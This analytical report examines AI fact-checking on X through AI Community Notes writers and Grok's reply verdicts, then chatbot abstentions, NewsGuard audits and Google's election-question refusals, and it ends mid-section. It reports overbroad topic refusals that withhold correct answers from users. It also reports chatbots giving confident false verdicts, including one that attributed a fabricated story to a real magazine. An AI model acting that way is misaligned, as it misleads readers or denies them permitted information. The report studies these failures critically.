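X announced its interface for AI note writers in July 2025 and admitted the first one that September. By early November, eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the notes shown publicly each day, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Purnell found that over the seven months to March 2026, AI wrote 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of those shown publicly. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all notes shown publicly, according to the news site Indicator.

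X turned out to be the main operator of these accounts, though Indicator had described the people behind them as a small group of hobbyists and researchers. Miller and colleagues report that X's own system, the Community Writer, used several accounts to write 52% of displayed notes in June. DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) reports that by October X was running the six AI writers that dominated the programme. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes collaborative notes, which X is also testing. After users flag a post, an AI drafts a note and people rate it.

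Unlike human note writers, AI note writers can only choose posts to check from lists that X provides. These lists contain posts that users have asked for a note on or have questioned in other ways, such as by asking Grok whether they are true. In June 2026 the longest list had about 24,000 posts a day, which together drew 8.1% of all views on X. A new AI writer must pass automatic tests on 50 trial notes. After that, its daily limit depends on its "hit rate", the share of its notes that X displays minus the share that raters reject. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500.

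Under these limits, writers benefit from predicting what raters will accept. The Community Writer uses one model to drop posts unlikely to end up with a displayed note and several others to discard weak drafts. From the longest list, it drafted notes for 76,787 posts in June but submitted notes for only 8,981. Its filters held back the drafts for the other 67,806. Many of those drafts may have been wrong or unnecessary, but readers could not tell these posts from ones that no AI had examined.

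### Are the AI notes any good?

Li and Bakker built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. But the AI had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51 for human notes). Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed almost equal shares, 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones.

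Individual raters preferred the AI notes. Politically neutral raters called 90% of them helpful, compared with 77% of the human notes. The AI's lead was about 11 points among left-leaning raters and 6 among right-leaning ones. Raters more often praised the AI notes' sources and neutral language, but they also more often said the post didn't need a note, typically because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

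Purnell's figures look much better for AI, with 18.0% of its notes displayed, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Part of this gap comes from the display rule, which kept X from displaying the 17.6% of human notes that were verifying notes. Without them, the human rate rises to 10.9%. AI writers also start from posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about anything. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts and found no such advantage in display rates, so much of Purnell's gap probably comes from which posts the AI writers cover. But their result comes from one AI writer, and others may do better.

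None of these measures shows directly whether a note is true. In October 2025 an AI writer drafted a note wrongly saying that a new television clip of a large protest in Boston dated from 2017. X never displayed the note, but screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted, CJR reported. Raters blocked other AI drafts that seemed not to reflect Donald Trump's return to the presidency.

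### More coverage, and different coverage

AI note writers have increased the number of displayed notes. The daily number rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, according to Miller and colleagues. In June, 42% of posts with a displayed note had no note by a person, and 30% had none by an AI. AI notes also take less of the raters' time. The Community Writer produced 52% of displayed notes but used 22% of all ratings, partly because it deletes notes whose early ratings are poor.

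Some posts in the 42% might have received a human note if AI had not written one first. A rough calculation suggests that AI has replaced some human work. If AI still wrote at least 52% of displayed notes in September, as it did in June, people wrote at most 48%, and their displayed notes had fallen to no more than 1.86 × 0.48, or 89%, of their number a year earlier. The gain from AI was several times larger than this loss. The last row of the table shows that a missing note would still be weak evidence if coverage of questioned posts doubled.

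The extra notes are spread unevenly across subjects. Li and Bakker compared the posts their AI had annotated with a sample of English-language posts that only people had annotated. Politics was the largest topic in both groups, at between a fifth and a quarter of posts. But about 5% of the posts the AI had annotated concerned conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, compared with 1.1% of those that only people had. Among posts that only the AI had annotated, 49% contained video, compared with 26% of those that only people had. People more often annotated posts that contained only text.

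Purnell found a similar pattern across all AI writers. They cited manipulated media in 39% of their notes, three times as often as people did, but cited outdated information less than half as often. They also largely ignored cryptocurrency scams, a common target of human notes. Indicator raised the same concern about uneven coverage across languages as well as topics. AI writers have therefore made coverage wider but more uneven. A missing note is slightly better evidence that a suspicious video is real than that an offer is not a scam or that a story is current. X runs most of the AI writing, so a change to its filters could quickly alter these differences.

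Li and Bakker's AI judged that 29.0% of the posts it received needed no note, and it abstained on another 6.9% because it could not find enough evidence. X later displayed notes written by people on 7.8% of the posts the AI had cleared and 12.2% of those it had abstained on. An abstention was therefore a worse sign for a post than a clearance, but readers saw no note from the AI in either case. People later wrote notes on 94% of the sports posts for which the AI lacked evidence and 33% of the political ones, so its failure to find evidence reflects the limits of its tools more in some subjects than in others.

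### The missing test

No published study seems to have tested whether Community Notes cause an implied truth effect. Twitter reported in 2022 that people who saw a note were 20% to 40% less likely to agree with the substance of a misleading post than people who saw the post alone. That result measures how notes affect belief in the posts they are attached to, not in the posts around them. Wack and Warren recorded which posts had notes but not what readers concluded from a missing note.

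The effect of missing notes could be negligible or harmful. Readers who know how rare notes are should conclude almost nothing from a missing one, as the calculations above show. But X doesn't display the coverage rate beside posts, and someone who often hears that volunteers and AI check the platform could overestimate it. Notes are displayed on 7.0% of false posts, far below the break-even coverage of 21% to 32% calculated earlier from the experiments of Pennycook and colleagues.

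Even a small spillover could matter when so few false posts carry notes. Miller and colleagues cite an estimate that reposts fall by 46% after a note appears. If notes had that effect on 7.0% of false posts, and all false posts were equally popular, a rise of just 3.5% in reposts of the other false posts would cancel the benefit. The true threshold is probably lower, because many people have already shared a post by the time its note appears. The second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues found a relative rise of 21%, but most false headlines there carried a warning. Nobody has measured how large the rise would be if only one false post in fourteen had a note.

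## Grok on X: verdicts only where a user asks

Grok fact-checks a post on X when a single user asks, without the agreement among volunteers that a Community Note needs. The user replies to the post, tags @grok and asks whether it is true, and the bot answers publicly beneath the question. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs a reply bot that works the same way. Grok's median response time in early 2026 was 59 seconds, according to *Fact-check?*.

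Grok therefore checks what its users see and doubt, and they tend to ask late. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months as a reply bot, March to May 2025. Half of the verification requests came more than six hours after the post. But where X eventually displayed a Community Note, users had already asked Grok in 85.7% of cases.

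X can also limit who may ask. It restricted the feature to paying subscribers on 12 March 2026, according to Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026). By October, *Fact-check?* described a looser rule that limits access only when demand is high, which is probably during major news events. Such a limit could shut out most askers, since only about one in nine people in Bobek and colleagues' data had a verified account, which X gives mainly to subscribers. GameRevolution's *X Restricts Access To ‘Ask Grok’ to Premium Users* explains that people who don't pay can still question Grok in a separate tab or on its website. Those answers don't appear under the post, so a claim may still look unchecked to everyone else even after many people have checked it privately.

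### Who asks, and about whose posts

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) tried to collect every English-language fact-check request that users sent to Grok or Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. The newest version of their paper, from September 2026, has two more authors and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*. According to *Fact-check?*, it counts 1,555,275 requests. The February version counted slightly more and reported that they made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

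Bobek and colleagues classified a larger share of prompts to Grok, 17.8%, as attempts to verify something. Another 36.6% asked for general information, 12.5% were part of a debate and 9.9% were jokes. Language may explain much of the difference between the two studies, because only 48.9% of the prompts were in English. If the 7.6% is English requests divided by interactions in all languages, assuming the same rate in other languages would raise it to about 15.5%. The categories also overlap, since someone who asks Grok for background on a claim may be trying to check it.

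A reply from Grok is not always a verdict on the post above it. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 threads from March to October 2025 for *@GrokSet* and found that people often call on Grok to settle political disputes. One user asked which of three Nigerian politicians was the most competent and credible, and Grok picked one. Most people had tried Grok only once. Those who came back used it less for checking and more for arguing, with debate making up 18.6% of their prompts, compared with 10.3% for one-time users.

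Renault and colleagues report that people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who ask Perplexity are much more likely to be Democrats. But users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. How often users ask about a post could depend on how widely it spread as well as how much they doubted it. If Republicans' posts do draw more questions each, a Democrat's post may lack a verdict only because fewer people thought to ask. Counting the "false" replies to each party's posts would then measure people's readiness to ask along with the accuracy of the posts.

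### How far the verdicts agree

According to the February version of the paper, the two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated. On 13.6%, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. On the remaining third, they differed less sharply.

Verdicts also depend on how users word their questions. The Quint, an Indian news site, describes a post comparing two Indian states. Grok and Perplexity both supported the post's claim when users first asked, but Perplexity gave a different answer when another user reworded the question, and a more detailed prompt produced an explanation of why the comparison might mislead. A post that many users ask about can therefore have several conflicting verdicts beneath it, and readers may see only one.

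For the September version of the paper by Renault and colleagues, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (57.9% against 59.3%). The gap was wider in the February version, which used 100 posts (54.5% against 64.0%), and Bobek and colleagues cite that older result as a reason for caution. All these figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, since two careful people can disagree about a half-true claim.

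Averages can also hide poor performance on breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of that conflict and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verifications. In *Who gets Grokked the most?* (2026), Mantzarlis adds that Grok confidently spread false information about the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran. Mantzarlis still thinks Grok's assessments may be more right than wrong at scale and may improve over time.

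### Who sees the replies

In Bobek and colleagues' data, the median Grok reply had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. The posts that people asked about averaged about 1.2 million views. A few very widely viewed posts pull that average up, but even under a post with 10,000 views, a reply with 44 impressions would reach fewer than one reader in 200.

The median describes a typical reply, but a typical reader may see a much more popular one. If 99 replies got 44 views each and one got 100,000, the popular reply would receive about 96% of all views. Attention does seem to be lopsided, since Migliarini and colleagues found an average of 38.8 likes per Grok reply, although the threads they sampled may also have been more popular. Within the same conversation, Grok's posts got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's replies did. People who read long threads may therefore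 see Grok's verdicts fairly often, even though most of those verdicts get very few views.

Few of the posts that people ask Grok about also get a Community Note. Among 69,157 such posts, Bobek and colleagues found that 11.2% had a request for a note, 4.9% had a written note and 0.9% had a displayed one. When users had asked Grok to verify something, the figures rose to 10.0% for written notes and 2.2% for displayed ones. After allowing for a post's popularity and other features, the number of times people called on Grok did not predict whether X would display a note. A post without a note may therefore still have a verdict from Grok further down the thread.

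Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used Community Notes activity from the three months before Grok launched as a reply bot to project activity for the next three months. Requests for notes, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below the projection. Three months is a short period for establishing a trend, and other changes at X could have contributed. But if people who would once have requested a note now ask Grok, they get a reply that a few dozen people see instead of a note under the post. The number of fact-checks could then rise while ordinary readers see fewer of them.

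### What a post without a reply tells readers

A post may have no reply from Grok because its truth or falsity is obvious, because few people have seen it, or because those who saw it did not want to question it. None of these reasons means that Grok checked the claim and found it true. Even when thousands of people read a post without questioning it, they may have already agreed with it.

How much a missing reply should change a reader's belief depends on which posts people question. Let p be the share of all posts that are true, q the share that somebody questions, and s the share of questioned posts that are true. The share of true posts among those that nobody has questioned is then

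(p − qs) / (1 − q)

This differs from p by q(p − s) / (1 − q). The fact that nobody questioned a post is therefore evidence that it is true only if posts in general are true more often than the ones people question. Grok's verdicts split almost evenly, which gives s = 0.514 if its errors in each direction roughly cancel out.

Nobody has published a good estimate of q. Posts on the longest list that X gives AI note writers drew 8.1% of views, but users can put a post on that list without asking Grok, so the share for Grok alone is probably lower. It could be much higher among the most popular posts.

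| Share of posts that are true | Share that somebody questions | Justified belief if nobody has asked |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 80.3% |
| 80% | 8% | 82.5% |
| 80% | 30% | 92.3% |
| 50% | 8% | 49.9% |
| 50% | 30% | 49.4% |

*Calculated with 51.4% of questioned posts true.*

In most of these cases, the fact that nobody questioned a post is very weak evidence that it is true. The exception is the third row, where users question 30% of posts and half of those turn out to be true, compared with 80% of all posts. For this to happen, users would have to question about 73% of the false posts and 19% of the true ones. If people spotted falsehoods that well among viral posts, readers would have good reason to trust a viral post that nobody had questioned.

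Even then, the reader would have to know that nobody had asked Grok. Someone scrolling through a feed sees the post but not the thread beneath it, where Grok would reply. They cannot tell a post nobody asked about from one Grok has called false, so seeing no verdict should change their belief even less than the table shows.

Seeing a question under a post is much stronger evidence about whether the post is true than seeing none. If 80% of posts are true but only 51.4% of questioned ones are, a reader who sees someone ask "@grok is this true?" under an average post should lower their belief that it is true from 80% to about 51% before reading any answer. Mantzarlis treats a large number of such questions as a good sign that a post could contain viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim. The figures in *Fact-check?* give this some support. By a rough calculation, posts in the sample that Grok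 judged false drew 1.35 questions on average, compared with 1.13 for those it judged true. An AI model classified 24.4% of the queries as rhetorical or as containing no question, but leaving them out raised the share of true posts only to 53.2%.

X's limit on free accounts can leave a user's doubts about a post unanswered. In March 2026, Grok began telling users who hadn't paid that the feature was for subscribers only, according to Futurism's *Chopping Grok*. Other readers could still see that somebody had doubted the post. An unanswered question should make them trust the post less than if nobody had asked, which is the opposite of an implied truth effect.

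### Would readers infer too much?

Asking Grok is so familiar on X that some readers might overestimate how many posts people question and how many people see the answers. Mantzarlis wrote in March 2026 that tens of thousands of users a day asked Grok for a fact-check. Indicator reports, from an early draft by Renault's team, that "Is this true?" was the most common message to the bot in the six months after it joined X. A reader who keeps seeing the question could wrongly conclude that if a post were false, someone would have asked about it by now and Grok would have exposed it.

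*Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 291 Americans saw headlines labelled as checked by an AI or by people. Participants trusted the two about equally overall, but they considered AI better at spotting warning signs across a lot of material and people better at weighing evidence from several sources. Believing that AI is good at scanning could lead people to assume that Grok reviews everything, when it replies only on request.

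Renault and colleagues tested the effect of the fact-checks in a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, and the abstract describes the effects as similar in size to those of professional fact-checks, without giving a number. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their responses split along party lines, which did not happen with Perplexity. Republicans were presumably more receptive, since they also ask Grok more often.

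In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) found less sign of such a split when chatbots had political leanings but no famous name. They built two chatbots on GPT-5.1, one searching left-leaning news sources and the other right-leaning ones, and instructed each to reflect its sources' leaning. In two studies with 705 Americans, participants rated their trust in political headlines, questioned a chatbot about them, and rated them again. Trust in false headlines fell by similar amounts whatever the chatbot's perceived politics. Trust in true headlines rose less when the chatbot was politically distant from the participant, but only if the headline was also far from the participant's views.

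Trust also changed when the chatbot was wrong or gave an inconclusive answer. If people interpret the lack of an answer from Grok with the same confidence, they could infer too much from that as well. However, these results may overstate how much weight ordinary readers give to Grok. Participants rated the same headline before and after the chatbot's answer, which invites them to show that they took the answer into account. The chatbots also gave at least one citation in 95.6% of their first answers, while only 30.4% of Grok's answers in *Fact-check?* named a source or gave a link. And participants had to question the chatbot themselves, whereas most people who see a Grok reply are reading someone else's exchange.

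There are also good reasons to expect a weak effect. Most replies reach almost nobody, and a reader who wonders about a post nobody has questioned can often ask Grok and get an answer in a minute. Grok also calls many posts true, and TRUE stamps removed the implied truth effect in the second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues. However, Grok's "true" verdicts are harder to notice than those prominent stamps because they usually appear deep in a thread.

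The public seems to know that Grok often answers "true". For *Fact-check?*, a survey company asked 1,000 American adults in September 2026 what share of fact-check questions Grok answers with "true". The median answer was in the 45% to 54% range, which includes the actual figure, but this was also the middle of seven ranges, which people with no idea would probably choose. A reader who wrongly believed that every questioned post turned out false would overestimate the chance that an unquestioned post is true. If 80% of posts are true and 8% are questioned, that reader would put the chance at 87% instead of the correct 82.5%. The survey did not ask what respondents would conclude about a post without a reply.

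No published experiment seems to have measured whether Grok's answers about some posts change belief in posts that nobody asked about. He and colleagues measured trust in headlines that participants had put to a chatbot. Bobek and colleagues did not measure readers' trust, and *Fact-check?* did not track whether beliefs changed.

The effect seems more likely to be weak among people scrolling through a feed, who rarely see whether anyone has asked Grok for a verdict. A larger effect is most likely in the threads under very popular posts, among people who look for a verdict, find none and trust Grok to have caught anything false. The partisan split suggests that these people are more often Republicans. An experiment that showed the same replies under an invented bot's name could therefore miss an effect that Grok's name produces.

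## Chatbots that decline or hedge when asked about viral claims

A chatbot asked about a viral claim may decline to answer or hedge. How much that reply should change a reader's belief depends on why the chatbot gave no verdict, which the reply often doesn't explain.

### Why a chatbot gives no verdict

A chatbot may decline to judge a claim because its confidence is low. A developer can have the system estimate how likely its verdict is to be right, for example by running the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree, and show the verdict only if the estimate passes a threshold. An abstention is then evidence that the claim is false if false claims are harder for the system to judge, and evidence that it is true if true claims are harder.

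The chatbot may also have searched the web and found nothing, or found sources that disagree. Finding nothing means little for a photograph of a flood taken twenty minutes ago, but it is strong evidence against a claim that a famous cathedral burned down last week. Conflicting sources show that people dispute the claim, but not who is right.

A company can also block its chatbot from answering questions on a whole topic, such as elections. The chatbot then declines to assess true and false claims alike, so a refusal is not evidence about whether a claim is true.

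### What a confidence threshold leaves out

In selective prediction, a system answers only when it is confident enough. Suppose people ask an AI about 200 claims, half of them true. It is 95% confident in its verdicts on 100 of them, 80% confident on 50 and 60% confident on the last 50. If these estimates are accurate, it will get 5, 10 and 20 verdicts wrong in the three groups. Suppose also that true claims are easier to judge because real events leave more evidence, so 60 of the first 100 claims are true, as are 25 of the next 50 and 15 of the last 50.

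| Confidence needed to answer | Claims answered | Error rate among answers | Share of unanswered claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 (100%) | 17.5% | – |
| 70% | 150 (75%) | 10% | 30% |
| 90% | 100 (50%) | 5% | 40% |

Raising the threshold makes the answers more reliable but leaves more people without one. Skipping 50 claims at random would have kept the error rate at 17.5%. The rate falls only because the system skips the claims that are hardest for it, so the unanswered claims are not a random sample.

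With a 70% threshold, a reader who gives every claim a 50% chance of being true should lower that to 30% after an abstention. With a 90% threshold, the system also skips the middle group, where true and false claims are equally common, so an abstention is weaker evidence that a claim is false.

Now suppose the company also bars answers about elections, and people ask about 40 election claims, half of them true. With the 70% threshold, 90 claims go unanswered, of which 35 are true. If every refusal is the same, the reader should give each unanswered claim a 39% chance of being true. If each refusal includes the reason, the reader can give the election claims a 50% chance and the rest a 30% chance.

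### Did fewer refusals bring more errors?

Audits by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and supplies data for AI guardrails, show what happened when chatbots largely stopped declining to answer. The audits began in July 2024, and each tests leading chatbots on ten false claims that are spreading at the time. Testers put each claim to every chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts an answer that repeats the claim as misinformation, even if it urges caution, and an answer such as "I do not have enough context" as a non-response.

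NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots' non-responses fell from 31% to zero between August 2024 and August 2025, while answers that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff", in which chatbots with web search stopped refusing to answer and began to rely on unreliable sites. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had also updated the chatbots to answer more prompts.

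But correct debunks rose too, from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard's (2025) press release also gives a broader fail rate, which counts non-responses as failures and fell from 49% to 35%. Whether chatbots got better or worse therefore depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

Readers can use NewsGuard's other monthly reports to test the trade-off over a longer period. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* gives the results of the first audit.

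| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Non-response | Debunked it | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 23% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% | 32% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 31% | 11% | 58% | 35% |
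| April 2025 | 28% | 13% | 58% | 33% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

*NewsGuard's figures, rounded. The last column, calculated from them, leaves out non-responses.*

Across these 11 audits, months with fewer non-responses had only slightly more false answers (correlation −0.24), which could easily be chance with so few audits. Without the two Augusts that NewsGuard compared, the correlation is +0.28, meaning that months with fewer non-responses tended to have fewer false answers too. In December 2024 the chatbots often refused and often gave false answers, and in July 2025 they did little of either.

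The choice of claims probably explains much of this variation. Each audit tests ten claims, so one claim that draws false answers from every chatbot under all three kinds of prompt adds ten percentage points to the false-answer rate. The rate rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, while non-responses fell by only five. By January 2026 it was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026).

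Even between the two Augusts, fewer refusals explain only part of the rise in false answers. In August 2024, chatbots declined 31% of prompts and gave false answers to 26% of the rest. If they had answered every prompt with the same error rate, the share of prompts that got false answers would have risen by 8 percentage points rather than 17. The declined prompts may have been harder, but chatbots would have had to get 55% of them wrong to account for the whole rise.

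A drop in refusals also cannot explain Perplexity's rise in false claims. According to The Decoder, it debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated false claims in 46.67% of its answers a year later. It had not refused any prompts in August 2024, yet it accounts for 4.7 points of the 17-point increase. Claude and Gemini also answered every prompt in August 2025, but their error rates were only 10% and 16.67%.

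### Chatbots and search summaries on foreign propaganda

In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with the AI summaries that appear above search results (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). They chose 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China or Iran since December 2025 and wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each. NewsGuard put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, and NPR collected the links and AI summaries from search engines.

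An answer counted as a debunk only if it rejected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise. The AI summaries also debunked most of the narratives, but less often than the chatbots.

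NPR also counted how often each tool failed to challenge a false narrative at all. Chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, and AI summaries more often. NPR's standard for search engines was lenient, because one relevant link that didn't uncritically repeat the falsehood was enough to pass, even if few users would click on it.

A search engine abstains, in a sense, when it shows no summary. Google showed summaries for 27 of the 30 questions, and they mostly debunked the narratives. Microsoft's Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the questions, and most of those failed to debunk the narratives. Bing may still have been withholding the summaries it had low confidence in, because a weak system can do badly even on the questions that are easiest for it. But search companies disclose little about when summaries appear, so users have no good reason to assume that Bing shows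 one only when it is confident.

Bing no longer generates summaries for the failed queries that NPR sent to Microsoft. The claims on NPR's list were all false, so the missing summaries are now evidence against those claims. A user who doesn't know this would have no reason to infer anything from a missing summary.

When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI gave a hedged answer that attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The answer didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until its sixth paragraph, then mentioned it again at the end. NPR did not count it as a debunk. Someone who stopped reading early would have seen only a false claim attributed to a respectable source, which is probably worse than the plain "unsure" answers discussed earlier.

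Google objected that the questions were rare and did not represent normal use. A more basic limitation is that NPR and NewsGuard tested only false claims, so a chatbot that called every claim false would have scored perfectly. The audits also don't show how often chatbots decline to answer about true claims, so we can't use them to calculate the likelihood ratio of an abstention.

### Before and after a fact-check appears

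In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing chatbots on claims it was about to debunk. Its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim shortly before publishing their article, and again after it appeared. Full Fact listed 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before publication and six after. A single entry can cover several models.

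Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 involved pictures or video. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model all said a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window was real. ChatGPT mistook a fire in Glasgow for one in Tel Aviv, and gave a street name, a date and the name of an Israeli news outlet. A confidence threshold can't prevent such errors if the system is confident when it is wrong. Some errors went the other way. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, called real footage of a market fire AI-generated.

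Grok appears in 23 of the 33 entries, ChatGPT in nine and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it put to each model or how often each declined to answer, so these counts can't be read as error rates.

OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts, not the pictures or videos themselves. This may explain some of the errors, but a chatbot that can't open a picture should say so, not call it real. OpenAI and Google also objected that Full Fact had used developer channels that most people don't use. Google said its public Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the fact-checks were probably already online.

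Answers often improved after Full Fact published its fact-checks. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture later gave a correct answer, and Grok and a Gemini model cited Full Fact in correcting other answers. Chatbots still made six errors after that, all on claims that chatbots had already got wrong. Five repeated the original mistake. In the sixth, Grok corrected its statement about Zohran Mamdani but denied that he was mayor of New York.

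Full Fact's retests don't show how much of the improvement came from its articles, since other reports may have appeared in the meantime. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of fact-checks more directly. The researchers asked 15 language models, some with extra reasoning ability or web search, to rate more than 6,000 claims on the six-point scale used by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The models could also answer "Not enough information". The researchers then repeated the test with summaries of related PolitiFact articles attached to each claim.

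| Model | Score on the claim alone | Score with six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| o1, a reasoning model | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o Search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

*Macro F1 from DeVerna and colleagues. It combines how often a model's labels are right with how many of the claims that deserve each label get it, and averages the result over the six labels. A perfect score is 1.*

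Reasoning ability added only 0.06 on average. With the right summaries, the small GPT-4o mini scored far higher than the more capable o1 did without them. These models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better when given only the claim.

But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict as well as giving evidence. For 98% of claims, one of the six summaries was about the claim itself, so the model mostly had to recognise that summary and copy its verdict. Web search had a similar advantage, since 46% of GPT-4o Search's answers without the summaries linked to the original PolitiFact article. The experiment shows that models can use an existing fact-check well, but it doesn't show that they can check a claim without one.

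A new viral claim has no fact-check to find. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news and warn that performance on it may be worse. A current chatbot might still find the original source of a video itself, but Full Fact's earlier round shows how often this can fail. False reports may also be the only ones available. NewsGuard partly blamed the errors in its June 2025 audit on reliable reporting that was scarce or came after the falsehoods. A search can then return several sources that agree but are all wrong, so a chatbot that abstains only when sources conflict will give a false verdict. Caution is also most useful at this stage, before corrections appear.

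The models in the PolitiFact experiment were poor at recognising when to abstain. DeVerna and colleagues counted an abstention as correct if the search had missed the summary about the claim, but models often gave a verdict in those cases and abstained when they had the right summary. They typically abstained on fewer than 10% of claims, but nearly twice as often on those that PolitiFact had rated "Pants on Fire", its label for ridiculous falsehoods. This may be because the search found the matching summary less often for these claims. An abstention was therefore evidence that a claim was false, whereas ChatGPT's "unsure" answers in the 2023 experiment had been evidence that a claim was true.

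### Google's rule on elections

Google introduced limits on election questions for its Gemini chatbot in late 2023. Tom's Guide's *Google just made a major change to its AI search engine* reported that in 2024 Google extended them to other AI products, including AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The company acknowledged that AI can make mistakes and said users relied on it for up-to-date election information. When asked about the July 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump, Gemini replied, "I can't help with responses on elections and political figures right now", according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*.

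Part of this policy was still in place two years later. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found in a quick test in June 2026 that Google's default search omitted AI content for election queries. Gemini and AI Mode, a separate AI search option, now answered them.

For *AI and Elections*, the American group States United put common voter questions to Google's default search in January and February 2026. Until 30 January, Google gave written summaries averaging 224.5 words. From about 2 February, many responses consisted only of links under the words "Here are top web results for exploring this topic," and the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6. Written summaries reappeared on some days, and spot checks suggested that Google still provided them for other topics.

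The old rule may not have caused this change. When States United asked Google's AI for the reason, the answer mentioned accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search more profitable. But a chatbot's explanation of its maker's decisions is weak evidence.

Google has since loosened its policy. In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026) announced in September that AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini would provide polling places, registration deadlines and results. Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) confirmed that official data would be available in AI Overviews. Neither announcement mentions disputed claims, such as a rumour that officials have destroyed ballots. The June test is therefore the latest published evidence that Google withholds AI summaries on election queries, and it is unclear whether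 any of the rule still applies.

A rule against answering any question on a topic blocks good answers along with bad ones. States United found no factual errors in the responses it collected from Google and ChatGPT in early 2026, though many were incomplete. A study by Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). States United asked how to vote and who was running, which official sources can usually answer. A narrower rule could let chatbots answer such questions and still withhold verdicts on disputed claims.

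Gemini's 2024 refusal identified the restricted topic, so readers could infer that it was not a judgement on the particular claim. But someone who searched for a rumour about ballots and saw only the list of links could not tell whether Google's AI had found no evidence, had low confidence in an answer or had not processed the question.

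## Coverage policies compared

Operators of an AI checker can't check every claim, but they can choose what readers see on the rest. They can show warnings only, add verification labels, mark posts as "not checked", publish the share of claims they check, or use separate marks for "checked, unresolved" and "not checked". They can also prioritize checking claims with the most reach and potential for harm, and add a random sample. A platform can combine several of these policies.

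To compare the policies, suppose 200 claims are circulating, half of them true, and an AI checks 50 true claims and 50 false ones. It correctly judges 45 of the true claims and 30 of the false ones, and cannot settle the other 25 it checks.

### What a missing verdict would mean

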